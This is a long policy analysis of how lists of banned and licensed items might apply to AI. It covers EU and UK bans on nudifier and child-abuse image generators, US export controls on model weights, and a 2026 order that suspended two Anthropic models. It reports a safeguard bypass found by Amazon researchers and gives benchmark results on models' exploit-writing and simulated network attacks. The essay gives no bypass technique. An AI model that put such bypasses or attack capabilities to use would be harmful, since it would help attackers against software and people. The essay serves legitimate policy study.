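A developer who wants to know whether a model can produce child abuse images has to try making one, and a successful attempt creates an illegal image. In November 2025 the British government announced an amendment to the bill that would let ministers authorise AI developers and child protection groups, such as the Internet Watch Foundation, to run these tests. It said testers could also check a model's safeguards against intimate images made without consent. Independent researchers without an authorisation would still risk prosecution.

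The defences to the child abuse offence would not have solved the problem, because they cover someone who helps Ofcom with its online safety functions but not a company that checks its own product before release.

The European approach is looser. The regulation says that the ban on child abuse systems should not prevent legitimate testing where national law provides a defence, so a tester who is protected in one member state may not be in another. It has no provision on testing for adult images. There, an official needs to find out whether the system would refuse to make a picture of someone who has not agreed. A tester can use a photograph of someone who has agreed, but consent makes the resulting picture lawful, so producing it may not be a failure.

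### What is in force

On 25 August 2026, the offences on child abuse image generators in the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* were still marked "prospective" throughout the UK, meaning they had no start date. So were the wider offence on guidance and a new offence of running or moderating an internet service to facilitate child sexual exploitation, which carries up to ten years in prison. The Next Web reported in its coverage of the Hugging Face audit that the UK planned to have its ban on nudification tools by the end of the year. Older British laws already make it a crime to create the images themselves, so the delay concerns the tools.

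### Three products under both laws

The two laws agree on the worst products and differ on general models. The table assumes that the British offences are in force.

| Product | EU ban | UK offence on child abuse generators | UK offence on nudification tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| General image generator with strong filters | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| The same generator without filters | Covered if the material is foreseeable and reproducible | Not covered | Arguable |
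| The general model's published weights alone | Doubtful | Not covered | Probably not covered |
| Adapter trained on one woman's clothed photographs | Depends on its purpose and who supplies it | Not covered | Depends on how a reasonable person would see it |
| Adapter made to produce abuse images of a child | Covered only as part of a system on the market | Covered, including possession | Not needed |
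| "Undress" website | Covered, unless it reliably obtains the depicted person's consent | Covered only if someone made or adapted it for images of children | Covered |

It is doubtful whether the EU ban covers published weights, because Article 5 prohibits AI systems, and under the AI Act a model becomes a system only when someone adds other parts, such as an interface. Recital 12 mentions open-source releases in discussing which corrective measures a provider can reasonably take, so legislators did not mean to exempt everything that is free to download. AlgorithmWatch had warned of side effects on open-source AI. Köver reports that the new rules address such concerns by treating a deliberately modified model, such as one with its safeguards removed, as a new development for which the person who modified it is liable.

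That puts the responsibility on the maker of the adapter, who is often a hobbyist. The AI Act counts a system as placed on the market only if someone supplies it in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not they charge for it. A person who uploads one adapter for fun may therefore be neither a provider who has placed a system on the market nor a deployer. The British offences apply to any person, including hobbyists.

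An adapter trained on clothed photographs is the hardest product to classify under either law. The same file can be used to make birthday cards or pornography, and its maker can describe it however they like. Under the British test, a court could look beyond the description to the sample pictures, the site where the maker posted the file, and the model it works with. It would be difficult to argue that an adapter has an innocent purpose if it works only with a model known for pornography. If it works with a general model and is posted on a general site, a reasonable person would have very little evidence of its purpose.

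The website is easier to judge. Its provider might write in its terms that users must have consent, so that images made without consent are officially not the site's purpose. In the EU the second case would then apply, because such images are a foreseeable result of a site that undresses people in uploaded photographs, and the terms do not prevent them.

### The first day of enforcement

*The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reports that nine of the ten most-visited nudifier sites were still accessible in Germany and Italy on the morning of 2 December. Indicator, a publication on digital deception, and Agora Digitale Transformation, a German think tank, did the analysis. In October the sites received more than 38 million visits worldwide, 6.3 million of them from the EU. *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (NewsIreland.EU, 2026) adds that Green members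 of the European Parliament commissioned the research, and that the tenth site, governed by Estonian law, appeared to have been taken down.

The operators of nine large sites had more than four months' notice after the regulation was published in July, but a check on one morning showed that they had not withdrawn from at least two of the EU's largest countries. A single check cannot show whether the ban will work. The ban's possible effect is also limited, because about five sixths of the visits came from outside the EU and could continue even if every member state blocked the sites. The visit figures don't measure the number of users or pictures, since one user may return many times.

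The researchers tested ten sites with a realistic AI-generated photograph, to avoid undressing a real person. None rejected it because of its content, eight began to undress it without payment, and six showed a nude result for free. The Austrian Green party (Grüne, 2026) concluded that none of the sites has effective safeguards. This is very likely true, but the test doesn't quite prove it, because the ban protects identifiable people and a site with a perfect consent check could lawfully undress a person who doesn't exist. Mantzarlis concludes more cautiously that regulators will need either full insight into how the sites process photographs or a legal way to test them with real pictures donated for the purpose.

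The sites relied mainly on tick boxes and pop-up warnings that asked users to confirm they had consent. At least two sent photographs to a model they labelled as Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Others can use the same model if these sites close. The sites also depended on mainstream companies such as Cloudflare and Google, and the researchers found advertisements on Meta's services for the platform behind one of the sites.

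These companies are easier to find than the sites' owners. The European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply* announced on the ban's first day that the Commission had sent requests for information to Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta. The Commission asked whether they had properly assessed the risks and what they were doing to stop the spread of nudification apps. It sent the requests under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, not under the ban itself. A request for information is an early step and does not mean the Commission has found that a company broke the law.

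The Commission says that app stores are often the main way people reach these apps. But in November 2025, Offlimits found no apps in the Apple and Google stores aimed specifically at making nudes, while it easily found websites for this through Google. Apps may have returned since, or may hide the function inside an ordinary photo editor. Judging by the Dutch evidence, the question to Google Search matters more than the questions to the stores.

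People can also reach nudifiers through "gateway" pages, which put a link to such a tool next to someone's biography or official portrait. For *Targeted and Ignored*, a policy brief from Agora, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They linked 50 members, 46 of them women, to sexual deepfakes in some way. They found manipulated images of eight members and gateway pages for 22, who may include some of those eight. Some of the remaining results may reflect deleted pages or mere misuse of a well-known name, so the 50 members did not necessarily all appear in such images.

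Gateway pages are hard to bring under Article 5 because they contain no AI system. Shultz and colleagues want the ban to cover them, as well as the misuse of open-weight models. The anti-torture regulation's rules on brokering and advertising offer a precedent, because a European firm can break them without handling the goods. Shultz and colleagues also want app stores, payment companies, hosts and domain registrars to be required to check whom they serve.

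Under the AI Act, fines can reach €35 million or, for companies, 7 per cent of worldwide annual turnover. Only the Commission's AI Office supervises systems embedded in very large platforms and systems built on a general-purpose model when both come from the same group of companies. It would therefore deal with Grok on X, while national authorities supervise small sites that use somebody else's model. Germany's authority is the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal network regulator, which Köver says received more than 40 new posts for its work on AI. Ireland's AI Office was about five months old when the ban took effect, and according to Grüne, Austria had not yet named an authority. Victims can complain to the authorities or go directly to court, but they first have to find out who runs the site.

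### The eight earlier prohibitions

The rest of Article 5 has applied since February 2025. In outline, it prohibits:

- manipulating people through hidden or deceptive techniques that cause significant harm
- exploiting people's age, disability or poverty in ways that cause significant harm
- scoring people on their social behaviour or character in ways that lead to unjustified treatment
- predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits
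- building facial recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet or security cameras
- inferring emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons
- sorting people by biometric data to infer traits such as race, religion or sexual orientation
- identifying people at a distance in public places in real time for law enforcement, with exceptions for serious cases

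The AI Act's article on prohibited practices has eight entries, and none of them names a kind of software that is illegal in every setting. A program that can lawfully detect that a lorry driver is falling asleep might be illegal to use for scoring how cheerful a call-centre worker sounds. For live facial recognition, the Act prohibits only the use, so a company may sell the system to a police force that is allowed to use it only in some cases.

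Like the new ban on image generators, most entries in Article 5 forbid selling a system for the prohibited practice. The difference is how much an official can learn from the product. An official can see what an undress website does from its first page, but can't tell from emotion software whether a school or a clinic will buy it. The new entries are the closest thing in Article 5 to a list of banned objects, though they don't cover general-purpose models.

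### Systems banned at home and sold abroad

The AI Act does not stop a European company from exporting a system that it may not sell in the EU. Under Article 2, as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Act applies to providers that place systems on the market or put them into service in the Union, wherever those providers are based. It therefore does not cover a Spanish company that sells an undress app only to a Brazilian firm for use on servers in Brazil.

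The European Parliament tried to prevent this. Its negotiating position of June 2023 would have extended the AI Act to companies based in the EU that supply prohibited systems outside it. The agreement Parliament reached with the member states that December dropped the extension. Amnesty International called the result a double standard, because European companies could profit abroad from technology, such as social scoring, that the EU considers an unacceptable threat to rights at home. The regulation of 2026 added new prohibitions with the same territorial limit.

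The anti-torture regulation bans exports but leaves trade inside the EU to national law, while the AI Act has the opposite gap. A legislator who copied the anti-torture model for AI would therefore add the export ban that the AI Act lacks.

Defenders of the final text could point out that it rests largely on the EU's power to regulate its internal market, while export controls normally rest on its power over trade. Putting an export ban in a separate law would meet that objection. They could also argue that whether several of the eight practices are banned depends on the setting, and a customs officer or licensing official could not tell whether emotion software was going to a school or a hospital. This objection is better, but it supports licensing exports according to the buyer rather than leaving them uncontrolled.

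Neither objection is very strong for a system built to produce child abuse images, because it would harm children wherever someone used it. National criminal law may already stop such an export. The British offence would do so once it is in force, because it makes supplying the generator a crime. The Act also covers British nationals and companies that supply one from abroad.

For nudifiers, the answer depends partly on how the seller does business. If a company in Estonia runs the website for customers overseas, a regulator could argue that the company is using the system in the EU, because the AI Act also covers deployers located there. That argument fails if the company sells a copy of the software. Nobody has counted how many European companies do either, but the Estonian terms of one of the ten largest sites suggest that at least one does.

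## AI models under licence: compute thresholds and the US order of June 2026

General AI models have too many good uses to ban, so a government that wants to control them through a list has to license them. The United States has tried this twice. In January 2025 its regulators put the weights of the largest models on a control list, but the control was never enforced. In June 2026 the Commerce Department required one company to get a licence before any foreigner could use its two newest models, and officials withdrew that requirement 18 days later.

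### Listing weights by computing power

The 2025 entry has the number 4E091 on the American control list. BIS created it in a rule that took effect on 13 January 2025. It covers a model's weights if the developer has kept them private and used at least 10²⁶ operations to train the model. An operation is a single calculation, such as multiplying two numbers, and 10²⁶ is a one followed by 26 zeros. Engineers often estimate the total for a language model with a rule of thumb:

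operations ≈ 6 × weights × training tokens

By this estimate, a model with 1 trillion weights reaches the threshold after training on about 17 trillion tokens. The total includes compute used for later fine-tuning but not for collecting or preparing the data.

BIS worried about models that could help people build weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks, and it needed something exporters could measure. It called computing power a "reasonable proxy" for a model's performance, because research shows that more computing generally gives better results when the design stays the same. Developers also set a computing budget before training, so a company knows in advance whether its model will need a licence. It could not be certain of this if the licence depended on a test for dangerous capabilities.

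BIS set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations partly because weaker models were already stored around the world and available from foreign suppliers. Government experts expected the next generation of models to make dangerous projects significantly easier.

Computing power is only a rough guide to danger. BIS acknowledged that companies with closed models had found ways to get more ability out of the same amount of computing, so two models trained with the same amount can differ a lot in ability. BIS gave the example of a risky model trained on chemical compounds or biological sequences. Such a specialised model could be far below the threshold, while a very large model trained only on weather records would need a licence. BIS said it would consider better measures if any became available.

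The rule required a licence for every country, and BIS planned to refuse most applications for destinations outside the United States and 18 friendly countries and territories, such as Japan and Germany. Companies with headquarters in one of those places could receive weights without a licence if they met security conditions, and could store them elsewhere, though not in China or other countries of concern. BIS refuses spiked batons because they have no good use, but it planned to refuse weights because a single leaked copy could give a terrorist group permanent use of the model, and nobody could recall further copies.

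Three exclusions kept the entry narrow:

- **Published weights:** a developer who posts weights for anyone to download needs no licence.
- **Closed models that an open one has overtaken:** a closed model is exempt if the best published model is more capable, because nobody has a reason to steal a file when a better one is free.
- **Fine-tunes of published models:** these are exempt if the extra training takes no more than 2 × 10²⁵ operations, or a quarter of the operations needed to match the best published model, whichever is higher.

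The exclusion for fine-tunes sets a numerical limit on further training, and an entry for a capability would need one too. The limit is 2 × 10²⁵ operations or a quarter of the operations needed to match the best published model, whichever is higher. If matching that model takes 4 × 10²⁵ operations, a quarter is 10²⁵, so the fixed figure applies. The quarter becomes the higher limit once matching takes more than 8 × 10²⁵. Training an adapter takes far fewer operations than either limit, so the entry would never cover a small fine-tune of an open model, however harmful.

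### A rule on the books that nobody enforced

On 13 May 2025, two days before exporters had to comply with most of the rule, the Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding the rule and told its staff not to enforce it. It called the policies "ill-conceived and counterproductive". According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the department also said that the rule would have stifled innovation and burdened companies with new requirements. The department was objecting to the whole rule, which mostly dealt with computer chips and capped the number that many countries could buy, so its objections are weak evidence on whether it made sense to list model weights.

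The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, said in a decision of 12 May 2026 that the rule was still legally in effect. The decision, *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), found that the department had only begun to rescind the rule, though many accounts treat it as gone. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sent a final rule to the White House for review in February 2026 but withdrew it in March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026).

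The entry would have done little to help officials stop foreigners from using a model over the internet. BIS had chosen not to add restrictions on apps and other online access, so that foreign customers could benefit from the models while the weights stayed in secure places.

### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic, an American AI company, released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the two share an underlying model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and the company gave it only to a few trusted partners for defensive security work. A week earlier, the White House had chosen a voluntary system for reviewing advanced models before release and disclaimed mandatory licensing, according to Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*.

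On the evening of Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an "is informed" letter signed by the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. The Commerce Department uses these letters to tell one company privately that it now needs a licence for certain exports. They have typically concerned sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular buyers in China, but this one covered any foreign person in the world, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

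The order came after Amazon researchers reported finding a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. The administration said it feared that hostile actors could bypass them too, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives a fuller account from David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI. Sacks said that the flaw was serious, that officials had asked Anthropic to fix it or withdraw the model, and that they reluctantly turned to export controls after the company refused.

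Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) disputed nearly all of this. The company said the letter gave no details of the danger, and the demonstration it had reviewed showed only a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known and that other public models could also find. It said no tester had found a "universal jailbreak", a method that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities. Anthropic argued that no company can yet prevent every narrow bypass, so the same standard would stop almost all new releases across the industry. It said it wanted the government to be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set by law.

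Anthropic had a large commercial interest in this argument, but others could check its claim, and it later named the rival and older models that had produced the same results in its own tests. The government published no technical evidence. Officials could still have replied that the model behind Fable 5 is much better at hacking than the older models, and that someone who finds a narrow bypass today may find a wider one next month. That is a reasonable argument for caution, but it applies to every strong model with imperfect safeguards, and the department restricted only Anthropic's.

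On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). It lifted the requirement on Mythos 5 for approved organisations on a list and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign staff. Bove puts the list at more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Lutnick kept the right to change it "at any time", and the controls on Fable 5 remained. The version with fewer safeguards therefore came back first. This order makes sense under licensing, because officials knew who would use Mythos 5, though it would look backwards if only the model mattered.

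Lutnick withdrew the requirement for both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access on 1 July. By then the company had trained a new filter that it said blocked the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time, though the filter also blocked harmless coding requests more often. It had also promised to give the government earlier access to future models and to provide staff to help test them. According to Anthropic, testers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If that was their view of the old safeguards, it is unclear why the department needed the order. The public record doesn't show whether officials withdrew it because of the filter, the promises or the reaction from customers.

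More than 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter asking Lutnick to lift the restrictions, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) points out that companies and government users in allied countries lost the models without warning or contractual remedy. Some had been using the models to defend their own networks.

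### Is an answer an export?

When a lawyer in Toronto asks a model in an American data centre to summarise a contract, her request and the summary cross the border, but the model's weights do not. Whether the company running the model has exported anything depends on whether the law is meant to control the weights, the answers or access to the model.

Rozenshtein thinks export law applies most clearly to the weights. But a control on weights would mostly affect Anthropic's foreign employees, not the lawyer, who never receives them. American law treats releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the country as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. The 2025 entry had exempted staff of American and allied companies from this rule. The 2026 order had no such exemption, so it could have barred some of the engineers who might repair the safeguards from using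 the model.

A model's answer can also be an export if it contains controlled technology. Just Security gives the example of a user abroad who gets a model to produce code for guiding a missile. Sending that code abroad may well need a licence, as emailing it would, but sending a summary of a contract would not. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that Lutnick's letter did not rely on this reasoning. The letter named the two models rather than a kind of answer, and did not identify any controlled items that the answers would help someone make.

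On access itself, the department was contradicting its earlier position. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three BIS opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which companies have relied on since. They advised that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. BIS took the same view of security testers who run hacking tools from American servers. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access. The bill suggests that many legislators thought BIS lacked that power, although they sometimes pass a law only to remove doubt.

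The department's best argument is distillation, in which someone trains another model on a model's answers to a huge number of questions. This can transfer some of the model's ability without the weights. The Harvard Law Review essay replies with a comparison to object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. Engineers can sometimes work back from object code to the source code, yet the regulations exclude object code from deemed exports. This reply is good for foreigners inside the United States but less useful for users abroad, because sending them a program in either form is an export, though with a hosted model nobody sends them a program. Because distillation takes so many questions, it would justify limits on heavy or suspicious use more easily than a ban on the lawyer's single question.

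The two provisions that Lutnick cited raise further doubts. One allows the department to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will go to military intelligence services in certain countries, such as China and Russia, but the order covered every foreigner, including the employees of allied governments. The other allows interim controls on emerging technologies and comes with a consultation and public notice procedure. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), four members of Congress asked whether the department had followed that procedure.

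On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, asked a federal judge to cancel the order, as The Next Web (2026) reported. The case could have settled the matter, but the government withdrew the order a week later, which may have left the judge with nothing to decide. Under the rules in force in June 2026, ordinary use of a hosted model was probably not an export. If Congress changes that, officials will have power over hundreds of millions of users and will need a way to decide which users matter.

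### What the order lacked

A German company that wants to sell leg cuffs can check whether they are on the list, read the test that officials will apply and tell those officials who the buyer is. Anthropic could do none of this on 12 June, and neither could a competitor trying to work out whether its own model would be next.

The members of Congress, two Democrats and two Republicans, sent Lutnick twelve questions on 18 June. They asked for the evidence behind the order, and asked whether other models had the same abilities, what would persuade the department to lift the requirement, and who would decide. Officials had good reason to keep the details of a bypass secret, but they could have published the standard they were applying, for example that they would act if a bypass gave an attacker much more help than existing tools do.

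Anthropic has proposed a scale of this kind with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale scores a bypass on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily people could find it. These are sensible things to measure. But the scale would restrain the same companies that are drafting it, and a government would want to decide for itself which scores trigger action.

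The order named two models, so it was clear to Anthropic, but nobody else could tell what the controlled item was. It also treated Fable 5 and Mythos 5 alike, although their safeguards were very different. An entry for weights would do the same, since both products run on the same underlying model. A list could distinguish them only by naming AI systems and setting requirements for their safeguards. As a middle way, Mayer Brown suggests that BIS put models with certain technical features into 0Y521, a temporary category of its control list. Every developer could then read the entry, but BIS would still have to find features that indicate danger better than computing power does.

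The models went offline because of the requirement to tell users apart by nationality. Given time, Anthropic could have asked every customer for a passport, but nationality is a poor guide to what someone will do with a model. A nationality check would block a lawyer in Toronto and admit an American criminal. Officials can consider how each buyer of leg cuffs is likely to behave, but they could not do this for every chatbot user.

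The letter of 26 June avoided this problem by approving organisations and leaving them responsible for their own staff. A licensing system for AI could work this way if it covered a few hundred or a few thousand institutions that want a model with reduced safeguards. Everyone else would use the version with full safeguards, without a licence. But the letter gave no criteria for joining the list, and an organisation could lose its place without notice.

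Officials also had few options between asking Anthropic to act and shutting the models down. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, criticises the lack of a standard process for judging such risks and choosing proportionate remedies. An order to block the reported technique within a week, or to suspend only the model's security functions, would not have affected the lawyer's contract summary.

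### Weights that anyone can download

A licence works only if a seller can refuse a buyer, but anyone can download open weights. BIS left them out of the 2025 entry, in line with the usual exemption for published information, because it judged that their benefits, such as letting small companies build products and independent researchers study safety, outweighed the risks for the time being. It also noted that the best open models were less capable than the best closed ones, and that no open model was known to have been trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

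The gap in hacking ability was smaller by July 2026. On 16 July the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion weights, and said it would publish them by 27 July. Britain's AI Security Institute and CAISI tested it together and published their results on 23 July. Woodward and Rogoyski report these figures:

| Test | Kimi K3 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Score on ExploitBench, which uses 41 recent flaws in a web browser's engine | 32 per cent | 24 per cent for the previous best open-weight model |
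| Flaws on which the model reached the most severe outcome, running any code it chose | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average for the most capable closed models |
| Average progress through a 32-step attack on a simulated company network | Step 17 | Step 28.5 for the leading American models |
| Attempts that completed the whole attack | 1 in 10 | 6 or 7 in 10 for the strongest closed models |

Kimi K3 was clearly behind, especially at the hardest part of writing exploits. But it completed an attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, and an attacker can try repeatedly. If each attempt independently had a 10 per cent chance of success, 20 attempts would give an 88 per cent chance of at least one success. Ten attempts are too few to establish the true rate, which could plausibly be from below 1 per cent to about 45 per cent. The simulated network was also weakly defended, and the overall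 score rests on a single benchmark.

The testers switched off the closed models' safeguards to measure the models' maximum capability, so the figures don't show what an ordinary customer would get from them. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. A criminal might therefore get more practical help from this weaker open model than from a stronger closed one that refuses. The American licence requirement of June applied only to closed models.

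Kimi K3 also exposes a weakness in the 2025 entry's rule that exempts a closed model from control once an open model has overtaken it. BIS meant exporters to compare models on "an aggregate of widely used benchmarks", most of which have nothing to do with hacking. An open model that did very well on general tests but was poor at writing exploits could therefore exempt a closed model that was much better at writing them. Comparing models on each dangerous ability separately would fix this, but exporters would then need the capability tests that the computing threshold was meant to avoid.

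The voluntary testing system that the White House completed in August also leaves out open-weight models, according to Park's *White House AI framework excludes open-weight models from federal security review*. A government could require its own developers to get approval before publishing weights. In the United States, such a rule would probably face a free speech challenge, and it would not have applied to Moonshot's decision in China.

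Licensing closed models may also push customers towards open ones. An article in Lawfare reports that the Japanese company Sakana advertised a model as having "frontier capability without the risk of export controls", and that the American defence contractor Palantir recommended open weights to customers who want to control their own systems. These sales pitches do not show how many customers switched. But when a customer does switch, there is no longer a provider who can watch for abuse.

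### Access tiers run by companies

Anthropic was already deciding who could use its Mythos models before the government intervened. Its Project Glasswing gives selected organisations access so that they can find and repair weaknesses in important software. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that the company released a public version with safeguards less than three months after admitting the first handful of organisations. Anthropic has since kept separate public and restricted tiers. In September it made Fable 5.1 generally available and limited Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and the life sciences, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

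In some ways this is a better licensed tier than the one for leg cuffs. Anthropic can watch for misuse after it admits a customer and cut off access the same day, which officials cannot do with exported cuffs. The company keeps customers' Fable 5 data for 30 days to investigate bypasses. It also knows far more about its models than a licensing office would.

But Anthropic earns money from the customers it approves. No law sets out whom it must refuse, as the anti-torture regulation does for officials, and a partner it turns away may find a competitor with looser rules. The arrangement has worked so far partly because very few companies have models this strong. A foreign hospital or power company that Anthropic leaves out cannot appeal to any authority.

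The government has begun to influence these tiers without taking responsibility for them. According to Mayer Brown, another AI developer announced on 26 June that, at the government's request, it was releasing its new models first to a small group of partners, whose identities it had shared with the government. The developer called this a short-term step. In practice it was a licensing decision, but the government issued no licence and published no test, and left nothing that a court could easily review.

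### The bills before Congress

By 4 December 2026 members of Congress had put forward three major proposals that would give this kind of decision a legal basis, and none had become law. Transformer describes them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. They differ mainly in how much a company would have to do first:

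- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for harm that their models do to third parties without anyone intending it. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

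Only the MONITOR Act would make permission a routine requirement, and the permission would be for the model's release, not for a particular customer. That resembles the approval of a new medicine more than a licence for leg cuffs. A regulator would examine the model once, and the company could then offer it to everyone. Officials would not have to check hundreds of millions of users, but they would have no say over who gets a version with fewer safeguards. Medicine regulators approve some drugs for sale only on prescription. An AI regulator could likewise approve a model on condition that the company restricts its most dangerous functions to vetted users, and could set the rules for vetting them.

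## Does the two-list model carry over to AI? The argument, premise by premise

Licences are an option for AI models that are too useful to ban. The anti-torture rules also have a banned list, and the case for copying it rests on five premises:

1. Some AI items have no practical use except abuse.
2. Officials can recognise these items before anyone uses them.
3. Banning them leaves legitimate work alone.
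4. People who want to commit the same abuse cannot do it cheaply with items that are not on the list.
5. Officials can update the list as fast as new items appear.

If all five premises hold, governments should ban items that are good only for abuse for every buyer, and reserve licences for items that also have lawful uses. The banned list would be empty unless such items exist and officials can recognise them, whereas cheap substitutes and slow updates to the list would only make a ban less useful.

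### Items with no use except abuse

Khlaaf and colleagues argue that AI systems contain no distinctive software or hardware that a government could restrict without restricting ordinary computing too. But a spiked baton is also made of ordinary materials, and the EU bans the finished baton without restricting steel. Their argument is a good reason not to list parts, such as learning algorithms, but it doesn't rule out a list of finished tools.

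Police and safety researchers study even the worst finished tools, which a critic could call a lawful use. But thumbscrews are on the torture list even though museums display them, so a use of this kind doesn't keep an item off the list. By the same reasoning, a generator built to make child sexual abuse images has no practical use except abuse.

Neither reading of "inherently abusive" covers nudifiers, because consenting adults can use them on pictures of themselves. This is why the EU's ban depends on consent. The premise is true of very few items.

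### Recognising them in advance

A tool made only for abuse may look harmless, because it is hard to tell a model's purpose from its weights and uploaders can give adapters innocent names and sample pictures. The Oxford researchers suspect that many uploaders did this.

But a seller has to tell customers what a product does, and officials can read the same description. An undress site that hid its purpose from regulators would hide it from most of its customers too. The premise is reasonable for products marketed to the public, but poor for files that people exchange privately, where the maker and the user already know what the file is for.

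### The cost to legitimate work

Officials will make mistakes, and these matter more when there are many items to judge. Suppose a website has 10,000 adapters, 100 of them made for abuse, and a reviewer classifies 95 per cent of each kind correctly. The reviewer catches 95 abusive adapters but also flags 495 of the 9,900 harmless ones, so about five in six of the flagged adapters are harmless. Customs officers seldom have this problem with spiked batons, because few harmless objects look like them.

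A broad entry can also deter people whose work is lawful. Security researchers feared this when they read the American draft on hacking tools in 2015. Drafters can reduce this risk with exemptions. The Wassenaar members later exempted information sent to people who repair flaws, and the EU's ban on nudifiers still lets developers train models that could draw a nude. Officials can also require two signs of an adapter's purpose, such as an advertisement and the training pictures, but more abusive adapters would then get through.

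With these precautions and a legal defence for testers, a short list of narrowly described products should do little damage. Listing a capability would do much more damage, because it would cover general models that people mostly use for ordinary work.

### Cheap substitutes

The argument is weakest on substitutes. Many general image editors will undress a person in a photo if simply asked, and a hobbyist can train an adapter at home in minutes. A ban on undress sites leaves the models and the training software available.

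But a ban can reduce casual abuse even if it doesn't stop a determined person, because most people who want such a picture probably take the easiest route. The ten most-visited nudifier sites had more than 38 million visits in one month, although anyone willing to set up a free model could make the same pictures. Civitai's ban on models of real people probably made those models harder to find, even though users moved some of them to Hugging Face.

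The premise is false for torture equipment as well, since a torturer can use a car battery. The EU bans the specialised tools anyway, partly so that European companies do not profit from torture. That reason applies equally to a company that sells access to a nudifier, but it is much weaker for an adapter that a hobbyist gives away.

### Keeping the list current

The EU took more than six years to move gang chains from one list to the other, while a developer can replace a deleted app within a day. In their proposed treaty on torture equipment, Amnesty International and its partners suggest that states revise the lists at regular conferences and tell each other when they add items to their national lists. Faster procedures would help a little, but even yearly conferences would be slow for AI.

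The wording of a list entry matters more than procedure. An entry that names a purpose stays current when products change, unlike one that names a product. For example, the EU's ban on nudifiers already covers undress sites that open next year, and its standard for safeguards rises as the technology improves.

The premises are hard to satisfy together because a product's purpose is harder to see than its features. If drafters describe a product narrowly, officials can recognise it and lawful work is safe, but makers can alter the product and users can find a substitute. A broad description covers the substitutes and lasts longer, but it also covers lawful tools. Most other AI items have this problem, but undress sites largely avoid it because the function that identifies them also attracts their customers.

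### Does a short banned list excuse everything else?

Even a well-drafted banned list could do harm by making whatever it omits look acceptable. A company could advertise that its product is not prohibited, and legislators might feel they had dealt with the problem. Amnesty International's *EU AI Act at risk as European Parliament may legitimize abusive technologies* states this worry in its title. Amnesty asked legislators to ban systems that label migrants and asylum seekers as threats, and others that predict movements across borders. If a parliament debates a list of unacceptable AI and leaves such a system off, the system's makers can cite the vote as evidence that it is acceptable.

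Amnesty nevertheless supports two lists for torture equipment, and its reasons answer part of the objection. The lists in its proposed treaty would set a minimum for national law, so states could control more equipment, and the treaty would encourage them to. The licensed list is supposed to stop people from assuming that an item is harmless, or acceptable for every buyer, because it isn't banned. Officials would have to refuse an export of pepper spray, for example, if there were a clear or substantial risk of torture. Amnesty would have them assess each export separately, rather than issue general licences for several exports over a period.

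This reply holds only if officials sometimes refuse licences. Over eight years, EU authorities refused fewer than 3 per cent of licence applications under the anti-torture rules. An exporter with a licence can also show critics that a government approved the sale.

Treating the banned list as a minimum that member states can add to also works less well for AI in Europe. The anti-torture regulation allowed member states to ban gang chains before the EU did. The AI Act generally prevents them from adding their own restrictions on the sale of AI systems, because legislators wanted common rules for a single market. The Act also has no licensed list for exports, so a system that it does not ban can usually leave the EU without permission, unless the dual-use rules cover it. The objection is therefore much stronger against a banned list alone than against one paired with a working licensed list.

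### Sorting six items

One way to test the model is to put different AI items through the same questions:

1. What exactly does the supplier hand over or give access to?
2. Does the item have a use, in the work for which people obtain it, that is not abuse and that a less harmful tool could not serve as well?
3. If it has no such use, can an official establish this without knowing the buyer? If so, ban it.
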